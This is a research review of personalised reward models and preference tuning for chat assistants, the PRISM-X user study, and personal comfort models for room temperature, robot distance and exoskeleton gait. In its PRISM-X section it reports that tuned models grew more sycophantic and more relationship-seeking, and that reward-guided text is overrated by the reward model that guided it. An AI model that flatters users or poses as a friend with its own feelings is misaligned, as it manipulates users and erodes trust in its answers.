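To test the model on new users, the researchers trained it on 140 people from Community Alignment and adapted it to the other 60. The population part alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Adapting to five pairs from each person lowered accuracy by 1.24 ± 1.29 percentage points, to 65.4%. With 50 pairs per person, accuracy was 66.1%, still slightly below the population part alone. Stronger shrinkage might have prevented the loss, but there is little reason to expect a gain, since even 50 pairs per person didn't produce one.

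### Could the method have found personal tastes?

The result would mean little if reward basis decomposition could not detect personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on the 60 simulated users described earlier, whose tastes they had set. All the users judged answers from the same set of 1,200. A reward fitted to each user predicted 91% of held-out choices, while a single shared reward predicted 52%.

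They then added an artificial preference to PRISM itself, along one direction in the reward model's numerical representation of answers. They removed any existing preference along that direction and split the users into two groups, one preferring answers further along it and the other preferring answers less far along it. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The personal rewards reached 88%, and a shared reward reached 57%.

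These controls show that the method can find strong tastes with as little data as PRISM provides. But the weakest taste the paper reports results for was half as large as the typical difference between two real answers, and real tastes may be much weaker. In both controls, the researchers also defined the tastes using the same numerical representation that the model takes as input, so the representation was certain to contain the information needed to find them. It may leave out things that real people care about. Even with simulated users, the method matched only about half of them to their own planted tastes rather than to another user's.

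The researchers say their result concerns what this method can recover from these data and does not show that individual preferences are absent. They used one underlying reward model and represented each person's taste as a single linear direction. The paper is also a preprint.

### The fault in LoRe's code

Bose and colleagues reported much higher accuracies for LoRe than later comparisons found. The main reason is the formatting fault described earlier, in which the released code put brackets around every rejected answer. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the general reward model before any fitting.

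They also found that the code mistakenly loaded part of an internal layer of the general reward model instead of the final layer, which produces its score. As a result, LoRe was compared with a meaningless baseline.

The LoRe paper dates from April 2025, before Eldagla and colleagues reported either error. They say private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicated that the formatting fault had affected the published accuracies. LoRe scored 63% on PRISM in Cai and colleagues' comparison, so the fault doesn't seem to have affected that test.

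An accuracy of 98% on real people's choices is suspiciously high, because people aren't that consistent. Dong and colleagues think that human consistency probably does not exceed 90%, and the small repeat-judgement study described earlier implied a limit of about 80%. Testing the model with a stranger's weights would also have exposed the problem. If it predicts a person's choices equally well with those weights, its accuracy does not come from information about that person.

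### Why the personal part adds so little

One possible explanation is that the people in these datasets differ little in lasting ways, and that much of their apparent disagreement is noise. If five raters had identical tastes and each picked their real favourite 85% of the time, they would disagree on 56% of pairs, including 16% on which they split three to two. The five busiest Reddit raters disagreed on 49% of pairs, including 27% on which they split three to two. Noise could therefore account for how often they disagreed, but not for how often they split three to two. The extra splits could come from real differences in taste, or from pairs in which the two summaries were almost equally good.

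Too little data per person explains the PRISM result better than it explains the results from the other datasets. In the simplest case, a person's taste is one weight on one feature, and the two answers in every pair differ by one unit of that feature. The typical error in the estimated weight after n pairs is then about 2/√n. With 15 pairs the error is 0.52, and a weight of that size would turn an even choice into a 63–37 one, so PRISM can reveal only strong tastes. In Community Alignment, the median person supplied about 135 pairs for training, which reduces the error to 0.17, or the weight that would produce a 54–46 choice. A moderate taste should show up there if one of the basis functions captures it. The busiest Reddit raters judged thousands of pairs each, and personal models still did no better for them than the pooled one.

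The problem may instead be the representation. Eldagla and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both used representations from general reward models, whose training ignored who made each choice. As Barreto and colleagues found with simulated users, such training may not produce the features that distinguish people. If so, adding more data or more basis functions to the same representation won't help. P-TTT trains the whole network, so it could learn new features. A useful experiment would train it on real people's choices instead of simulated ones and compare its predictions from a person's own history with its predictions from a stranger's.

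Finally, the prompt may already reveal the user's taste. PRISM participants chose what to ask, and a pooled reward model uses the question when it scores the answers. If people who ask for help with a prayer tend to like religious answers, the pooled model can learn this without any data on who is asking, which leaves less for a personal model to add. On Reddit, the raters judged summaries of other people's posts, so the posts revealed nothing about the raters. The gain from Meta Reward Modeling was about twice as large there as on PRISM, which fits this explanation, but the Reddit raters also supplied more data. Community Alignment could separate the two effects because it includes prompts that many participants shared. If personal weights helped on those prompts but not on prompts that people wrote themselves, the prompt would be the more likely reason for the small gains.

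## Do people prefer answers from a model tuned to them?

People prefer a model tuned to their own past choices over a generic one, but they like a model tuned on everybody's choices almost as much. The most direct evidence comes from *PRISM-X*, an experiment published in May 2026 in which 530 people compared four models without knowing which was which. Held-out accuracy can't answer this question, because a user benefits only if the policy writes better answers.

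### From ranking answers to writing them

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether more accurate personal reward models lead to better answers. They used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged but steers it as it writes. At each step, the system takes the policy's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one the score

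ln π(token | text so far) + λ rᵤ(token | text so far)

Here π is the policy's probability for the token, rᵤ is the user's personal reward, and λ controls how much the reward counts. The system adds the token with the highest score and repeats. All users share one policy, so there is no need to train a separate one for each user. But the reward model has to score unfinished answers, and most reward models are trained only on finished ones.

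The researchers first checked whether this combined score, applied to finished answers, ranked them as the user had. They then used Kendall's τ to compare how the methods ranked on this test and on ordinary held-out accuracy. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings score about 0 and identical ones score 1. On Reddit TL;DR, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy, and on PRISM between 0.17 and 0.29. On PRISM, none of the seven personal reward models beat the pooled one even in held-out accuracy, where the pooled model scored 64.5% and the best personal one 62.7%.

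To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues needed examples of what each user would have written. They built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each preference pair, the preferred title is the researcher's own and the rejected one belongs to a similar paper. The policy wrote a title for each abstract, and the researchers measured how many words it shared with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for a policy with 7 billion parameters:

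| Method | Held-out accuracy of the reward model | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF (modified to score single answers) | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Eight of the user's past examples in the prompt, chosen at random | – | 47.4 |
| Eight of the user's past examples in the prompt, chosen for relevance | – | 48.9 |

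PReF's reward model was barely more accurate than chance, and the titles generated using it were about as close to the real ones as those generated using the pooled model, most likely because neither reward changed the policy's word choice much. Across all methods and policy sizes, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and word overlap with the real titles was slightly negative.

However, Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste. A suitable title depends mostly on the paper, so a reward model that had no information about the author still picked the right one 85% of the time. Authors might also like a title that shares few words with their own. The experiment covers only reward-guided decoding, and choosing the best of several outputs or tuning the language model might make better use of the same reward models. The results show that a developer can't choose a personal reward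 model by its accuracy alone, but they are weaker evidence of how much users stand to gain.

Part of the explanation applies to any reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy gives a blunt and a cautious answer equally often, and two reward models both score the cautious one higher, the first by 2 and the second by 0.02. Both are perfectly accurate on this pair. The training signal is p(1 − p) times the gap, where p is the probability of the cautious answer. This is 0.5 with the first model and 0.005 with the second, so the policy would learn 100 times more slowly from the second. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which used reward models that were not personal, likewise found only a weak positive correlation between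 accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

Scoring the finished text with the reward model that guided it doesn't show whether people prefer it. When Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to compare its own guided titles with unguided ones, GenARM, a pooled model, scored the guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, although they were slightly further from the real titles. Guidance tends to produce text that the reward model overrates, and scoring that text with the same model can't reveal the error.

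### Four models and 530 returning participants

*PRISM-X* avoided these problems by asking the users themselves. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had all given preferences for the PRISM dataset in late 2023, and they came back in September 2025. Each compared four models:

- **Generic.** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.
- **Pooled tuning.** The same model after direct preference optimisation on the PRISM participants' choices.
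- **Individual tuning.** The same model after P-DPO on the same choices, with a learned vector for each participant.
- **Prompting.** An untuned Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers randomly varied the model's size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and the description, which was either demographic facts alone or those facts plus GPT-4o's summary of the participant's preferences.

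Participants completed the procedure once for each of four types of conversation: anything they liked, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The last type was not in PRISM. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for each.

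| | Generic | Pooled tuning | Individual tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, relative to generic | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

Tuning on everybody's choices produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Individual tuning added 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). On opening answers, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). These figures imply that people choosing only between the two tuned models would have picked the individually tuned one about 53 times in 100. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, they showed no clear preference between the two (p = 0.31).

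Even the 1.46 points may not come from knowledge of the individual. P-DPO uses a different training objective from ordinary direct preference optimisation, which could have produced a slightly better model for everyone. The experiment could have tested this by giving some participants a stranger's vector, but it didn't. Participants also rated the individually tuned model 1.45 points higher than the pooled one for how personalised it seemed, but they may have assumed that good answers were personalised. In 79% of cases, the opening answer they liked best was also the one they found most personalised.

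The researchers suggest that the pooled model may have done so well because people's preferences overlap more than expected. They also suggest that people who raised the same subjects as two years earlier would have been using a model already tuned on choices that they and similar people had made about those subjects. The original study also collected only about 46 ratings per person.

Prompting did worse than no personalisation. Its average rating was 59 when the prompt included a summary of the participant's preferences and 52 when it contained only demographic facts. The generic model's average works out at about 59, so most of the drop seems to have come from telling the model a person's age, gender and job without saying what they liked. The researchers did not optimise their prompts and call these conditions "a non-competitive baseline" compared with the best commercial systems.

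The ratings also come from testing only one small model, tuned on choices between the much weaker chatbots of 2023, which were told to answer in under 50 words. A stronger policy might make better use of a personal vector, or it might leave less to improve. Still, the experiment includes the pooled comparison that Shenfeld and colleagues' trial of PReF with 28 volunteers lacked. Without that comparison, the whole 5.78 points in *PRISM-X* would have looked like an effect of personalisation.

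### Longer answers, flattery and friendliness

The tuned models wrote longer answers, and people tended to choose longer answers. The tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted ones. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of an answer being the favourite.

If length itself made people prefer an answer, the tuned models' extra 49 characters would multiply their odds of being preferred over the generic model by about 1.25. The actual figures were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. Prompting produced answers 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would multiply its odds by 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80. Length could therefore account for nearly all of prompting's disadvantage and most of pooled tuning's advantage. When the researchers adjusted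 for length, individual tuning kept a significant lead over the generic model on all three main measures, while the effect of pooled tuning shrank more than that of individual tuning.

People who choose a longer answer from four on a screen may not want long answers every day. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 cases from conversations with a Chinese AI assistant that users had marked as unsatisfactory. Excessive length, misunderstood requests and incomplete tasks together made up 64% of the faults, and factual errors made up 7%.

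*PRISM-X* also used GPT-5.4 to score the tone of the answers from 1 to 10. Tuned models, pooled and individual combined, scored 0.50 points higher than untuned ones for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend with feelings and experiences of its own) and 0.46 higher for specificity. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

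Multiplying each change by its effect gives about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. The split is rough because these are correlations, but it suggests that more of the improvement came from concrete, relevant content than from flattery. The comparison combines both kinds of tuning, so it doesn't show whether individual tuning made answers more sycophantic than pooled tuning did.

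How much participants liked a model was also only loosely related to how they used it. In 72% of cases, participants would pay most for the model they rated highest. But their explicit judgements matched their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first or wrote to most, only 30% to 39% of the time. Random agreement among four models would be 25%.

### Would simulated users have given the same result?

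The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, a statement of their values and their description of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models and then ranked them.

| | Kendall's τ with the participant's ranking | Identified the participant's favourite model |
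|---|---|---|
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 69% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means that the simulated user ordered 61% of pairs of models the same way as the person it was imitating. A τ of 0.11 corresponds to 56%, and the participants' own consistency corresponds to about 79%. The last figure comes from comparing participants' ratings and rankings from the same sitting, so it might be lower if they had done the two on different days.

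The simulated users seemed far more accurate about the participants as a group than about individuals. The overall scores they gave the models correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from real people, although a high correlation is not hard to reach with only four models. Individual errors can cancel out in an average. For example, the simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the first model in their input best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while people had only a slight bias towards the last position. Because the researchers randomised the order, the simulated users' bias made their individual predictions worse but favoured no model overall.

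The simulated users reading real conversations got the overall order right except that they placed pooled tuning above individual tuning. Developers need that comparison to decide whether personal models are worthwhile. The other version of the simulated users got the whole order right despite being worse at predicting individuals, so neither version gives reliable evidence about such a small difference.

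People brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, whereas the users simulated by GPT-4o tended to bring up standard debates such as universal basic income and remote work. The simulated users' messages scored 3.4 for sycophancy on the 10-point scale, compared with 1.2 for people's. When real people sent more sycophantic messages, they tended to get more sycophantic replies, but when simulated users did, the replies became less sycophantic, so a developer who used these simulated users to look for mutual flattery would miss it.

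These findings weaken PReF's win rates on the PRISM profiles more than the other earlier evidence for personal reward models, because GPT-4o supplied the preferences from the same kind of profile. The win rates show that PReF can learn the preferences GPT-4o attributes to a participant, but those may be a poor match for the participant's own. The findings do less to weaken tests with simulated users who follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the more honest answer, because these users don't imitate anybody in particular. Such tests still show whether a method can detect a strong taste, but not how often real users have one.

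GPT-4o is an old model, and better simulation methods now exist, including some that train the simulator on people's actual behaviour. Hong and colleagues propose checking any simulated user or automatic judge against real users' feedback before relying on it. For personal models, this check needs to be done separately for each person, because agreement on averages can hide poor predictions about individuals.

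### Memory and user profiles in newer assistants

Commercial assistants usually personalise answers by adding saved memories or a profile to the model's instructions. The weak prompting conditions in *PRISM-X* don't show how well this works with stronger models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged answers to their own questions, and the result depended on which model wrote the answers. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer written with memories by 48% to 36% when Claude Opus 5 wrote both and by 44% to 35% when GPT-5.2 did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answer written without memories by 60% to 31%. The researchers had selected questions where memories changed the answer a lot, so memory probably matters less in everyday use.

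Automatic judges chose the version with memories much more often than users did. When users had a strong preference, they chose it 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the memories, chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model chose it 81% of the time. A developer who tuned an assistant with either judge would probably make it refer to personal details more often than users want.

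The researchers then fitted their own reward model to the users' judgements. It predicted 73% of strong preferences, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for always choosing the version without memories. The model uses one set of weights for everyone, and the researchers tested it on people absent from its training. People were more likely to prefer an answer with memories when the memories were relevant to the question and the answer's assumptions about the user were justified, although longer answers with more headings had an even larger advantage. People therefore seem to partly agree on when an answer should use personal information, and a pooled reward model can learn what they agree on.

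A longer trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found that personalisation made little difference to how people rated a chatbot. It randomly assigned people to one of three versions and analysed the 992 who completed five daily conversations about relationships. One version kept no information between conversations, the second received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third received a profile based on a survey that took about 26 minutes. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but they did not find the personalised versions more useful, competent or appropriate, or feel closer to them. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days at much the same rate in all three groups.

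Personalisation did affect some behaviour. After the first conversation, people were less inclined to take advice from either personalised version, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with summaries had no earlier conversation to draw on at that point, so the instructions to personalise may have caused this. People also disclosed more about themselves over time to the version with summaries, but did not report that their conversations were more intimate.

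Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed an advantage as small as the one for individual tuning in *PRISM-X*. Each participant also used only one version, and people who consistently prefer one of two answers when they see them side by side may be equally satisfied with either on its own. Neither this trial nor the memory study tuned a model on individuals' choices, so it remains unknown whether individual tuning would add more to a stronger model.

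### Which methods do users accept?

*PRISM-X* participants also rated six ways of personalising an assistant on usefulness, comfort and how much control they left to the user. Methods based on explicit input, such as stating preferences or rating answers, averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from other information. Participants found psychological traits and physiological responses the least acceptable sources. Chat history came in between because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

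Personal reward models do well by this standard because they learn from choices people make deliberately. Profiles like the one in *UXBench Pro*, which include a user's age band, region and the price class of their device, rely largely on the kind of inference that participants liked less. Even so, among the same 530 people, the share whose written preferences included personalised guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

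Acceptance also depends on the task. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) asked 20 people about ChatGPT's use of personal information in software work. They generally welcomed it when it saved effort or added something relevant, but some who were planning a project found it unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted. Fourteen looked through the memories ChatGPT had saved about them. Their main concerns were privacy and whether each memory was appropriate to keep, and some wanted to separate memories about a project from memories about themselves.

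## What do room temperature and robot distance show about fitting a model to one person?

A model fitted to one person's votes on room temperature predicts that person's votes slightly better than always guessing their most common answer. Attempts to use fewer votes by adding data from similar people have not beaten simple guesses. Room temperature and the distance a robot keeps are comfort parameters, meaning physical settings that suit one person. They test personal fitting more simply than written answers do, because people can say directly whether a setting is too high or too low.

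### A model of the average occupant

Engineers usually predict thermal comfort with the Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), which P. O. Fanger published in 1970. It predicts the average rating that a group of people in the same room will give its temperature, on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The formula estimates the balance between the heat a body produces and the heat it loses. Its inputs are air temperature, radiant temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and physical activity. Fanger derived it from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mostly of college age. Two people in the same room who wear the same clothes and do the same work get the same prediction, even if they prefer different temperatures.

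Building standards use the PMV to choose conditions that should satisfy 80% of occupants, but real buildings often satisfy fewer. *Cohort comfort models* (Quintana, Schiavon and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of about 90,000 survey responses in which roughly 40% of occupants were dissatisfied with the temperature. One reason is that people prefer different temperatures. *Personal comfort models* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) cites a laboratory study in which preferred temperature had a standard deviation of 2.6 °C, all else being equal. If preferences follow a normal distribution, a room kept at the average preferred temperature is at least 2.6 °C too warm or too cold for about one person in three.

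*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared the PMV model's predictions with 56,771 individual votes from field studies around the world. The model predicted the right point on the scale for 34% of the votes.

Any model of the average would miss many individuals. If people's votes vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of one point, a model that predicted the average exactly would be right about only 38% of people in a group whose average was neutral. But the PMV was also wrong about averages. When it predicted a vote of +2, the average vote was only about +1. Since 41% of all votes were neutral, always guessing "neutral" would have been right more often than the PMV.

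Cheung and colleagues also fitted a model that used only air temperature, and it predicted the votes in this database better than the PMV did. So even if a personal model predicts votes better than the PMV, that does not show that predicting comfort requires a personal model.

### Heated chairs in a Californian office

Kim and colleagues studied 38 office workers in northern California who used chairs with built-in heating strips and fans between April and October 2016. Three times a day, an online survey asked whether they would prefer to be warmer, cooler or neither. The researchers matched 4,743 answers with data on each person's use of the chair, the conditions at their desk, their clothing, the time, the weather and the building's ventilation. They fitted a separate model to each of 34 people, leaving out four who always answered "no change".

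The paper gives a median accuracy of 0.73 for the personal models, compared with 0.51 for the PMV and a second population model based on outdoor temperature. These figures are AUC scores, on which random guessing scores 0.5, not percentages of correct predictions. The 0.73 comes from trying six algorithms and keeping whichever did best for each person. The best single algorithms had a median of 0.71.

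The researchers did not compare their models with a baseline that always guesses the person's most common answer. That baseline would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, even for someone who nearly always gives the same answer, so the personal models did learn something from the data. But AUC doesn't measure how many more votes the models would predict correctly than the baseline would.

The population models were unlikely to score above 0.5, because the office was mild, mostly between 22 and 27 °C, and the researchers used fixed thresholds to convert each model's output into one of the three survey answers. The outdoor-temperature model scored exactly 0.50, with no variation between tests, for 30 of the 34 people, which suggests that it predicted "no change" every time. The personal models also had up to 67 inputs, far more than the population models. Since nobody fitted a pooled model to the same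 inputs, the gap between 0.73 and 0.51 combines the benefit of fitting to one person with that of having more data about the surroundings.

The most useful input was the person's own use of the chair, since someone who has just turned on the heating has already shown that they want to be warmer. This input alone gave an average score of 0.69, and adding all the others raised it to 0.73.

### How many votes does one person need to give?

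*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a personal comfort model needs from about 60 to 200 votes per person. The lower figure comes mainly from the office study, in which Kim and colleagues added each person's votes five at a time. The model's score first stopped changing for two steps in a row after 64 votes on average.

Hirsch and colleagues argue that the point where a model's score levels off is a poor guide to how much data the model needs, because the score can level off briefly and then change again. Kim and colleagues saw this happen for some people, and the scores of four people's models never levelled off. Other estimates come from very few participants. Kim, Schiavon and Brager (2018), in a review also called *Personal comfort models*, list one estimate of 90 votes that came from a single person. Hirsch and colleagues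 found no clear levelling-off in their own data, even for the people who had voted most.

The total number of votes can also be misleading, because a model can't learn when someone wants to be cooler unless that person has sometimes asked for it. The 72 new people whom Hirsch and colleagues recruited gave an average of 110 usable votes each over four weeks, but only about seven were for the person's rarest answer. A common rule of thumb, which some statisticians dispute, is to have ten examples of the rarest answer per input. Under this rule, a model with six inputs needs 60 such examples, or about 970 votes in total, which would take about eight months to collect at the same pace.

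Mild rooms cause part of this shortage, just as near-identical chat answers hide differences in taste. Someone who is comfortable all day reveals little about which temperatures would make them complain. Hirsch and colleagues recommend that future studies control the temperature so that people experience conditions they dislike, which is like showing chat users contrasting answers.

### Borrowing votes from similar people

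Quintana and colleagues proposed cohort comfort models to reduce the number of votes needed. They sorted people into groups, called cohorts, and fitted one model to each group rather than to each person. This resembles the methods for text that infer a new user's reward from people who made similar choices.

The researchers assigned a new person to a cohort in one of two ways. A cold start used only a questionnaire about characteristics such as sex, personality and life satisfaction. A warm start used a few of the person's votes. The warm-start cohorts grouped people who gave the three answers in similar proportions, people whose personal models predicted each other's votes well, or people who were similar in both respects.

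The 2022 paper tested this on 55 people in two datasets. With up to ten votes from the new person, cohort models improved predictions for half of the people in one dataset, by 8% on average and up to 36%. In the other, they improved predictions for a third, by 5% on average and up to 46%.

Hirsch and colleagues repeated the tests on 20 people from the original Singapore data and on their 72 new participants. The second original dataset was unavailable. Three of the team, including Quintana, had worked on the 2022 paper. They held out one person at a time and added simple guesses for comparison. These are the median results for Singapore:

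| Method | Votes predicted correctly | F1-macro |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model | 74% | 0.51 |
| The person's own commonest answer | 70% | 0.33 |
| Best warm-start cohort | 69% | 0.31 |
| Commonest answer among other people | 64% | 0.27 |
| Random guess, in the proportions of ten of the person's votes | 61% | 0.39 |
| Best cold-start cohort | 58% | 0.29 |
| Pooled model | 52% | 0.28 |

F1 measures how well a model predicts one answer. It is high only if the model finds most of the votes for that answer and is usually right when it predicts that answer. F1-macro averages this score over the three answers with equal weight, so a model that never predicts the rare answers gets a low score.

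The warm-start cohort beat the pooled model by 17 percentage points, but the pooled model was so poor that always guessing other people's most common answer also beat it. The cohort did no better than always guessing the person's own most common answer, and its F1-macro was lower than that of random guesses based on how often the person gave each answer in ten votes. Those guesses are a crude personal model that uses no information about the room. A few votes from a new person were therefore useful, but using them to choose a cohort had no clear advantage over using them directly.

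Among the 72 new people, every method predicted a median of between 71% and 78% of votes correctly. The cohort models' F1-macro was about 0.30, close to the pooled model's, while personal models reached 0.41. Personal models did best on both datasets and both measures. In Singapore, they beat always predicting each person's most common answer by four percentage points, after about 230 votes from each person.

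The researchers also deliberately put people into the wrong cohorts, which is similar to testing a personal reward model with a stranger's weights. For cold starts in Singapore, the wrong cohort did better in some cases and worse in others. With cohorts based on satisfaction with life, the right one predicted 41% of votes and the wrong one 59%. In the 2022 paper, five of the six questionnaire-based groupings also did better with the wrong cohort. The questionnaires gave little information for forming cohorts, because no score in the new data had a correlation above 0.23 with people's preferences, compared with 0.45 for air temperature.

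The accuracy of warm-start cohorts did depend on who was in them. In Singapore, the right cohort predicted 69% of votes and the wrong one 26%. But the replication used the true cohort assignments, and a building manager with only a few votes from a new occupant might choose the wrong cohort.

### Lopsided votes and a leaked row number

One person in the Singapore data shows why accuracy alone is misleading. Of this person's 231 votes, 225 were "no change", four were "cooler" and two were "warmer". The personal model predicted 224 votes correctly, or 97%, but missed all six votes for a change. Always guessing "no change" would have been right 225 times, one more than the model. The F1-macro for that strategy would have been only 0.33, because F1-macro averages the scores for the three answers, which would be nearly 1 for "no change" and 0 for the other two.

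A single person's lopsided votes can also produce a large average improvement in accuracy, even if nobody else benefits. For example, another participant answered "cooler" 97% of the time and probably supplied most of the "cooler" votes in the data, so a pooled model fitted to everybody else would rarely predict that answer. If the pooled model got 2% of this person's votes right and a cohort model got 74%, the improvement would be 3,600%, about as large as the biggest that Hirsch and colleagues found. For the typical person, the best cohort method improved accuracy by about 8% in Singapore and hardly at all among the new participants.

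A pooled model does misrepresent the person who always wants to be cooler. But it takes only a few votes to recognise this, and the problem can be corrected by lowering the thermostat.

Hirsch and colleagues also found information leakage in the published code, meaning that the model used information it should not have had. The code listed the columns to leave out instead of the columns to use, so it accidentally kept the row number as an input. The data covered several seasons, so the row number indicated roughly when each person had voted.

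For example, suppose 200 votes are listed in date order. In the first 100, from a cool season, 70 people want to be warmer and 30 want no change. In the last 100, from a hot season, 20 want to be warmer and 80 want no change. Always guessing "no change" is right 110 times, or 55%. A model given only the row number can guess "warmer" up to row 100 and "no change" after it, which is right 150 times, or 75%. The model has learned nothing about any person or about how temperature affects comfort, and its rule would be useless for new votes from row 201 onwards.

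The researchers removed the row number but could not tell whether it had affected the published results, because there is no record of exactly which version of the code produced them. Another possible source of leakage remained, because the people in the training and test sets lived through the same weather in the same city. A model might still have benefited from patterns that would not hold elsewhere.

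### How close should a robot come?

The distance a robot keeps is also mainly one number. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) had 19 people chat with a humanoid robot 187 cm tall at four distances. Average comfort was 8.3 out of 10 at two metres and 7.6 at half a metre. At each distance, individual ratings ranged from below 3 to nearly 10, so people differed from each other far more than the average changed with distance. Some of these differences may reflect how people felt about the robot regardless of distance. Everyone started far away and moved closer, so they may have got used to the robot.

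The researchers then tried to predict comfort from eye movements, using one model for everybody. Their best model was right in 51 of 76 cases. Its published precision and recall imply that people were comfortable in 49 of the 76, so always guessing "comfortable" would have been nearly as accurate.

In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*, Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) asked people directly instead. They started with a general model trained on ratings of 1,300 artificial scenes. It predicts discomfort on a scale from 0 to 100, using inputs that include the robot's distance and angle, wall positions and room size.

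To adapt the model to one person, the researchers used a tablet that showed a virtual robot in the real room. The robot repeatedly approached from different angles, and the person pressed a stop button when it reached the most comfortable distance. The researchers then refit only the model's final layer to these responses, much as some methods refit the last layer of a reward model to one user.

For 24 university students, the average prediction error fell from 16.4 points to 12.0 when the robot's approaches were chosen at random. With an active method, which chose the approaches least like the original training data, the error fell only to 13.9. The researchers suggest it did worse because it sampled a narrower range of angles. PReF's question-selection rule outperformed random questions in simulations, but this result shows why such rules should also be tested on people.

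The study compared the adapted models only with the general model before adaptation. That model had never been trained on this robot, this room or this way of collecting answers, so adapting it to a different student's answers might have helped almost as much. A version tuned on the other 23 students together would have shown how much of the improvement came from fitting the individual. The test measured prediction error, not whether people felt more comfortable when the robot followed the adapted model.

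Even a direct report of a distance contains errors. The same students also stopped a physical robot, and the average distance they chose differed from their virtual one by between zero and almost a metre. The physical robot moved at 0.33 metres per second and took about a second to halt, which alone would add a third of a metre unless people allowed for it. A model based on the virtual distances reduced the discrepancy by 58% to 88% for the people with large differences. Fifteen older adults, the system's intended users, also tried both robots. The paper reports their opinions of the system, but not whether adapting the model to them reduced its errors. Nine said they would use the tablet to personalise other aspects of the robot's behaviour.

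### Tuning an exoskeleton's walk

A powered exoskeleton moves its wearer's legs in a gait with several settings, such as step length and step duration. Wearers find it hard to rate a gait's comfort with a number, so researchers ask them to compare gaits. With CoSpar, an algorithm Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2020, the wearer tries different gaits, says which felt better and can suggest a change, such as a longer step. CoSpar uses these answers to choose which gaits to try next.

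ROIAL, which Li and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, maps a wearer's preferences across the whole range of gaits instead of searching for a single favourite. The wearer also gives each gait a rough rating, which ROIAL uses to avoid gaits the wearer is likely to find unsafe or uncomfortable. Three non-disabled people tested it with four gait settings, and their preferences were similar in some respects and different in others. This is too small a group to show how much personal tuning improves on one well-chosen gait for everybody.

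### How these settings differ from rewards for text

| | Room temperature | Robot distance | Exoskeleton gait | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to fit | One | One, though it can vary with angle and room | A few | Many, and nobody has a complete list |
| When the person notices an error | Within minutes | Almost at once | Within a few steps | At once for length or tone, perhaps never for a false statement |
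| How to undo it | Change the temperature | Move the robot back | Stop and try another gait | Ask for another answer, unless the person has already acted on the first |
| Can the person set it directly? | Yes, unless others share the room | Yes, with a stop button | Partly | Yes for length or layout, less easily for warmth or tact |

A vote for "warmer" shows both what needs to change and in which direction. If someone's preferred temperature lies between 18 and 28 °C and they never make a mistake, five such votes can narrow it to a range of about 0.3 °C, because each vote halves the range. But a choice between two written answers doesn't show which of their differences mattered. Finding someone's preferred levels of eight qualities with the same relative precision would take 40 error-free votes, each about only one quality.

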